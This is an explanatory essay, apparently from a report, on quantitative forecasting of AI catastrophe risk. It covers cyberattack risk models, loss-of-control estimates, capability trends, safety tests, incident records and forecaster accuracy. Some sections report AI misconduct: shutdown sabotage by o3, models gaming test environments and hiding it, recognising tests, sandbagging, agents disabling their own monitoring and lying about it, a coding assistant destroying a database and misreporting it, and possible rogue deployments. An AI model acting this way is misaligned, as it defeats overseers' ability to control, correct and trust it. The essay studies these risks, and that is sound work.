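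The first step is to choose scenarios. The team lists combinations of types of attacker, target and method (560 for cyberattacks) and discards implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence system. It favours scenarios with precedents and those where AI is likely to make a difference, and adds a few newer ones for variety.

In the second step, the team breaks each scenario into factors. It divides the probability of success most finely, into the stages an attacker has to complete. Each stage's probability assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier stages, as in Carlsmith's argument. A stage belongs in the model only if failing at it would stop the attack. A detailed breakdown makes the probabilities easier to estimate and shows where a safeguard would help most, but it can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single, broader judgement.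 Experts may also imagine different routes, in which case their combined estimates might not describe any attack that could happen.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. The team bases this estimate on incident reports, statistics and case studies, and an expert checks it. To test this check, the team changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer and invented reasons for the false values. The reviewer objected to all three, which is reassuring, though the test involved only one person on one occasion.

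Next, the team picks indicators of how much AI could help, which so far have been scores on tests of hacking ability. The fifth step estimates the uplift from AI by turning those scores into changes in the factors. An expert might have to assume that a given test problem is the hardest an AI can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to complete a particular stage. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. After a discussion with the other experts, they answer again.

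The last step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from the range one expert gave, calculates the total risk, and repeats this many times with experts chosen at random. This produces a range of estimates of the expected annual loss, which shows, for example, how likely that loss is to exceed $1 billion. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average loss, so it doesn't fully allow for rare, enormous losses, which is a serious limitation for catastrophic risk. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates risk where such losses matter, and that analysts should model them separately.

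### Nine cyberattack scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six steps to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 judgements and then revise them. This took about eight weeks and cost $10,000.

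The team lacked the resources to repeat that for the other eight scenarios, so it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven scenarios, the estimated annual damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest relative increase. The estimated risk was much higher still when the estimators assumed an AI that could solve every problem in the two hacking tests. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and none of the four factors in the formula explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

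The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts gave a reason, that present AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall probably came from the shape of the estimates. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the team's method works out the mean as

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

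Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline for the damage is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $20 million. The mean is about $4.8 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at $2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the mean drops to $2 million, which more than halves the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way.

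The team could compare human estimates with the language model's in only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small business. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies the factors, the gap in the total was larger, and the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The totals for the other eight scenarios may be too low for the same reason, though it could also be the human estimates that were wrong.

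The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts who disagree with the group should be less certain, but the correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some hardly adjusted their uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Comparisons within a scenario may be more useful. In the human experts' estimates for the small business, gaining extra access rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines for attackers without AI, but the order reversed for attackers using the AI of late 2025. A company that planned its defences around the old order might spend money on the wrong ones. All nine models assume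 that defenders don't respond to the change. The team justifies this with evidence that attackers adopt AI faster, but the assumption becomes less believable for forecasts further ahead.

### One broad question or many narrow ones

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, suspects that experts' direct estimates of harm would be more accurate than a total calculated by multiplying dozens of narrow estimates. For example, an analyst could describe a new AI system and its capabilities to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. Roger would still want the experts to explain their answers, with rough calculations if those helped.

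His main reason is that the factors affect one another. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses become large, companies will spend more on defence. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10%. A model that holds everything else constant will show the damage doubling. If the higher profits also attract twice as many attackers, the damage quadruples, but if companies respond by strengthening their defences, it may hardly rise. An expert who answers the broad question can take such reactions into account. The SaferAI model does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, as its designers acknowledge.

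Roger also objects to treating agreement on narrow questions as an advantage. If the experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organisers chose that structure themselves, which hides the disagreement instead of settling it.

The SaferAI team replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. The team also cited a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which uses studies from 1988 to 1996 to support breaking questions down, but admitted that these studies are old and may not apply to its kind of model. Experts who answer a broad question may also have quite different attacks in mind, which makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about the risk or are interpreting the question differently. A defender can use a detailed model to see where the risk comes from and what to fix.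 The team conceded that it didn't know whether the benefit of narrow questions remains when the answers are combined, and agreed that the biggest drawback of its models is probably that they are static.

Both sides are partly right because they use models for different purposes. Roger's approach seems at least as promising for estimating total damage, since reactions by attackers and defenders could easily outweigh errors in any single step. But a total alone doesn't help decide which step to defend. The superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's argument show that the two approaches can give different results even with the same people. SaferAI would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to check the narrow ones, but hasn't yet had the time or money.

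### How far the models reach loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method can be adapted to loss of control, but several of the inputs it relies on are missing for that risk. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so analysts have a baseline for them, but they have no equivalent for an AI system that escapes its operators' control. There are also no records of how often the relevant safeguards fail against a system cleverer than the people who built them. In the exchange with Roger, the SaferAI team said it was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

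A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie model, with threats that could cause the loss of control on the left and its consequences on the right. The six threats include an AI that improves itself rapidly, one that seeks power, one that hides its real goals, and deliberate misuse. The six consequences range from infrastructure collapse to human extinction. Each threat has two or three barriers, such as safety testing, monitoring or international rules. The analysts multiplied the probability of each threat by the probability that all its barriers fail, added the six results, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with slightly different inputs. The median estimate was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

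The inputs come from surveys, reports and individual experts, including Carlsmith and the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Few of these sources estimated the quantities used in the bowtie. For many of the barriers, the analysts inferred the value and state in the table of inputs that there is no direct quotation for it. They present the result as in line with expert opinion, which is almost inevitable because the inputs come from the same body of opinion.

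The layout of the diagram affects the estimate as much as the inputs do. Misuse has the lowest starting probability of the six threats, at 10%, compared with 15% for rapid self-improvement. Yet misuse contributes about 2.5 percentage points to the total and self-improvement only 1.6, mainly because the analysts listed two barriers against misuse and three against self-improvement. Adding a third barrier against misuse to the diagram would lower the estimated risk of losing control even if the actual risk stayed the same.

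The interval is also misleadingly narrow because each run drew every input separately, so values that were too high tended to cancel out values that were too low. Experts who overestimate one threat will probably overestimate the others. When the analysts moved all six threats to their lowest or highest values together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. Barriers can also fail together. For an AI that hides its goals, the preprint gives the three barriers failure rates of 60%, 50% and 45%. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail 13.5% of the time, and this threat adds 2.7 percentage points to the total. If whatever defeats the strongest barrier also defeats the other two, all three fail 45% of the time, and the threat adds 9 points.

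The preprint also gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. It describes this as the severity once control has been lost and treats the low figure as a sign that the later barriers mostly work. That conclusion is an error, because the formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives a severity of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up the scores of six overlapping consequences.

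*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) is more cautious about precision. It explains why probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of analysis used in WASH-1400, is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

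Their framework asks assessors to examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and to trace how each could lead to harm in society. Assessors rate likelihood and severity in bands that each span about a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

Probability bands reflect an assessor's uncertainty better than a figure like 12.8%, but the uncertainty grows when the assessor multiplies bands together. If a harm requires three steps and each has a probability between 1% and 10%, the harm's probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator might ignore a one-in-a-million risk but ban a system over a one-in-a-thousand risk. Bands are still useful for sorting risks that are far apart, and critics can dispute the specific assumptions that the assessor writes down.

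Choosing better numbers for a risk model does not help with a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) treats this as the central problem in analysing risks from advanced AI. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on experience covers just the first group. The paper proposes that teams regularly write detailed disaster scenarios, and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate each one's likelihood and cost. The writers would then revise their scenarios and add new ones, gradually moving events out of the unimagined group.

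The proposal has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, at a stated time and street corner. Such detail lets an insurer count the buildings and workers it covers in the area. But insurers estimate only the losses, assuming the attack happens. The proposal also requires a probability for something that has never happened. Underwriters have much less experience estimating that, and for loss of control it is harder than estimating the losses.

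Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent of the writers. This should help counter the tendency to judge a vivid story more likely than a bare claim, since a writer who has spent weeks on a scenario is a poor judge of its probability. They also expect detailed scenarios to reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters have more chances to spot something implausible when a story has to explain every step, including why nobody intervened.

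## Capability trends, safety tests and incidents as warning signs

Forecasters have no past cases of catastrophic loss of control to count, but they can draw on a growing number of measurements of present-day AI. They use measurements such as test scores and incident counts as risk indicators, which can justify raising or lowering an estimate of risk. An indicator is useful for this only if it is more likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If it is equally likely in both, it should not change the estimate, however alarming it looks.

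### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

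P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 12-hour horizon and b is 1 (a convenient value, not METR's), the curve gives it a 33% chance on a 24-hour task and an 80% chance on a three-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

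The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do an employee's daily work, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced colleague would. When METR judged AI work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially.

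Horizons have grown very quickly. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, they rise from 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes for the last. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings beyond that. The date when AI reaches it depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses to fit the trend:

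| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set, it was 165 days since 2023 instead of 131. Even forecasters who allowed for a faster trend have guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. That forecast soon looked too low, because Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

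METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. In October 2026, Metavert's comparison had no figures for newer frontier models, so the trend line does not cover the systems forecasters most want to know about.

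A related measure is what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters for control because written reasoning is one of the things people monitor. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's 50% horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

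All these trends concern when an ability may arrive. A model that can do a month of useful work without help can probably also do a month of harmful work. But the time horizon measures only capability, not propensity or opportunity, the other two factors that Bengio and colleagues named for severe loss of control.

### How much AI research AI does

The trend could steepen if AI takes over the research that produces better AI. Governments and companies would then have less time to react, which is the main reason LEAP's experts estimated higher risks under rapid progress.

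OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks how much the company's researchers use AI agents, how their work has changed, and the output, including experiments and lines of code. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

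A success rate of 46% does not make research 46% faster. If AI did 46% of all the work instantly and perfectly, people would still have to do the other 54%, and research would go

1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.9 times as fast

If people also had to check the AI's work, and checking took a fifth as long as doing it themselves, the speed-up would fall to about 1.6. It could be smaller if researchers have to wait for computing power, or larger if agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

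In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that improves itself alone. Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to every new model without making each improvement come faster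 than the last.

A better model shows that a self-improvement process worked once. The stronger claim that the process itself is getting better needs a different kind of evidence. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process, so luck could explain many of the other successes. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have improved the procedure for making improvements, only four compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point and with the same budget.

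Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also propose measuring the consequences of automation, such as whether it speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee the research. These are harder to measure than lines of code, but more relevant to forecasting catastrophe. If safety research accelerated as much as the rest of AI research, faster progress might add much less to the risk.

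### Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies

Companies test models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and their own rules tie safeguards to the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below "High" in self-improvement. METR agreed that Sol, the strongest of the three, could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That was reasonable, but an argument from the trend is weakest at ruling out a sudden jump above it, which is the possibility that worries people most.

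Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testing was too weak to reveal the ability. AI is also progressing faster than the evaluations built to measure it, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute.

Tests for tendencies are harder to interpret, because the result depends on the situation the testers invent. The Institute for Security and Technology describes experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI misbehaviour, on whether models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged it less often but still did so sometimes. The experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't establish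 how often to expect it in ordinary use, because the rate changes with the wording of the instructions.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Put the chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency at 10%, and assume that a model without it always passes the test. If a model with the tendency fails 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%

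Now let a model with the tendency recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever it does. It will fail only 18% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.82) / (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

A clean test result is strong evidence of safety if the model behaves the same way outside tests, but almost worthless if the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior. Developers know about this problem, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation.

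METR found Sol's fairly open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour and would probably also catch something worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. This warning is sensible, but it makes visible faults hard to use as an indicator, because a forecaster could treat either many or few of them as a reason for more worry. To learn anything from a fall in visible faults, outsiders need to know whether training removed the behaviour or taught the model to evade monitoring, which METR says requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

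METR came closer to such access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether the agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

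Unlike a single test, this approach covers all three of Bengio and colleagues' factors. It still depended on the companies' goodwill, because they could withdraw without the public being told and could redact non-public information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not very relevant to its assessment.

### The 2026 incident record

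Incidents in real use are less artificial than tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

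The list is not a random sample. Eighteen of the cases are ones METR picked from its own capability tests because they were interesting. Another 21 come from documents Anthropic published about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it discloses rather than how badly its models behave. Companies shared the last two cases anonymously. Meta took part in the assessment, but outsiders can't tell whether either case was Meta's. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

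By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It has also published findings from a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. These two cases weaken the most reassuring finding in METR's list, though OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence.

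Disclosure can lag well behind events. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Incident counts for recent months are therefore likely to rise, and an apparent decline may only reflect late disclosure. The counts also don't account for the number of agents in use. If companies ran three times as many agents as the year before and recorded twice as many incidents, incidents per agent would have fallen by a third.

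### From small incidents to large ones

Even a complete record of small incidents would not fix the rate of catastrophes. Imagine that AI agents cause 1,000 incidents a year costing at least $10,000, about 100 costing at least $100,000 and about 10 costing at least $1 million. One way to continue the pattern is a power law, in which the number of incidents falls tenfold whenever the damage rises tenfold. For damage of at least x million dollars, the yearly number is

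N(x) = 10 / x

Another possibility is that something limits the damage, such as the amount of money or equipment an agent can reach before people stop it. The same curve with a cut-off around $20 million is

N(x) = (10 / x) × e^(−x/20)

| Damage of at least | Power law, incidents a year | With cut-off, incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 999.5 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 99.5 |
| $1 million | 10 | 9.5 |
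| $10 million | 1 | 0.6 |
| $100 million | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| $1 billion | 0.01 | Practically zero |

A year of data would not be enough to distinguish the two curves, because the number of incidents would vary by chance much more than the curves' predictions differ. But the power law predicts a $100 million incident every ten years on average, while the other curve predicts one every 1,500 years. One such incident would therefore favour the power law by a factor of about 150. Ten years without one would be much weaker evidence against the power law, which gives that outcome a 37% chance.

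Counting more small incidents does little to resolve this. Finding out whether there is a cut-off helps more, for example by checking what agents can reach and how quickly people can stop them. Large incidents could also be more likely than the power law predicts. Both curves rest on the assumption that large incidents are bigger versions of small ones, but an AI that avoided harmful actions until it was likely to succeed would cause few small incidents first. Someone who thinks this plausible will find a record of few incidents far less reassuring than someone who expects AI failures to resemble industrial accidents.

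### Indications and Warning

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed using a method called Indications and Warning to combine scattered signals into an agreed warning level. Intelligence agencies developed the method after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts imagine how a threat could unfold, list the signs they would expect to see, collect evidence of those signs, and raise the warning level when enough appear. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it.

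The institute's scenarios fall into two groups. In one, people gradually hand over decisions to AI or become unable to resist it. In the other, an AI system gets round its safeguards and acts without authorisation. Drawing on working-group discussions, interviews and two crisis exercises, the institute chose seven indicators:

| Indicator | What the AI system does | What monitors could look for |
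|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits susceptible people or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with the target's susceptibility |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A return to old behaviour after a safety update |
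| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access or tools beyond its limits | Unusual permission requests or network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal | Good results in training, poor ones in new settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned | Unlogged changes, declining truthfulness |

Capability trends, safety tests and incidents are much better warning signs for the second group of scenarios than for the first. To notice a gradual handover, analysts would need other indicators, such as the share of important decisions that nobody reviews.

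The warning levels run from 0 (no observed indications) to 5 (failed controls and ongoing large-scale harm). At level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

One of the institute's own examples is hard to place on this scale. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operators that they could not restore the data. As an isolated incident, this belongs at level 2. But it also involved concealment and measurable harm, and the institute sees deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, all of which point to level 4. Because the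 criteria for level 4 are joined by "and/or", two careful analysts could place the same event two levels apart. The institute takes no position on the current level.

The comparison with military intelligence also has limits. An army has to move troops and fuel before it invades, so analysts know which preparations to watch. Nobody knows which steps would have to come before a loss of control, and the institute warns that it could happen by routes no one has foreseen. Its framework does not cover AGI, although AGI seems the most likely source of a catastrophic loss of control. Some of its evidence is also weak, because a good indicator should be rarer in a safe world. For example, the institute counts insecure AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation. One study found vulnerabilities in about 12% of 7,700 files, but careless code would be common whether or not a loss of control was close.

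The method is more convincing as a way to prepare decisions than as a way to estimate probabilities. The institute cautions that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond, so people need to decide what to do before a high level is reached. A company could decide now that after two confirmed cases of concealment in real use, an agent will lose its network access until someone has found the cause. Its managers could follow that rule even if they disagreed about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

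## How far the forecasts can be checked, and what AI forecasters add

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against a record of outcomes, as daily weather forecasts can. Researchers have instead examined how well the same people forecast on questions that now have answers, and whether people who disagree can change each other's minds. More recently, they have also put the questions to AI models.

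### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

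The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An assessor averages the score over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time gives an average of 0.25, and saying 30% every morning in the rainy town gives 0.21. On a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 as of October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

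Now suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Ten years pass without one. The sceptic had given that outcome 99.9% and the pessimist had given it 90%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by

0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

Someone who had trusted the sceptic and the pessimist equally should now lean towards the sceptic by 53% to 47%. If neither changed their figures, it would take 29 decades without a catastrophe to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by 100 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

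The Brier score barely reflects the disagreement either. After ten safe years, the pessimist's score is worse by 0.01. On an everyday question about something that happens, forecasting 60% instead of 70% worsens the score by 0.07, so one such question can outweigh several forecasts of catastrophe.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) estimated how hard it is to detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, an assessor would need about a hundred million forecasts from each using the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Using the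 Brier score, the assessor would need about a trillion from each.

These figures are so large because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which would account for about a thousand of those questions. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 one-in-a-million events expects about three to happen, and almost certainly none will. But nobody has hundreds of settled questions that resemble the end of humanity, and someone who is good at judging the risk of volcanic eruptions may not be good at judging this risk.

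### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
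|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four lines, by factors of 2.2 to 3.7. These results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at exams too. Multiplying the four factors would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but that would overstate the evidence by treating the results as independent.

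Experts on climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters, but this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

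Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

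The researchers also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. During the tournament, participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, but skill at predicting real events shows no such pattern. The results therefore don't support a claim by superforecasters that better forecasters worry less, or a claim by AI experts that their greater accuracy on benchmarks backs up their fears. A modest link could still exist, because 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

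The next batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument

AI experts and superforecasters had done little to change each other's minds during the tournament. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out what drives such disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasting and discussion, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

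They forecast existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A prosperous world in which AI held all the power would not count.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between their estimates.

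The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, usually by 2030. A consistent forecaster's possible changes of mind have to balance. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who starts at 25% and thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%:

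0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

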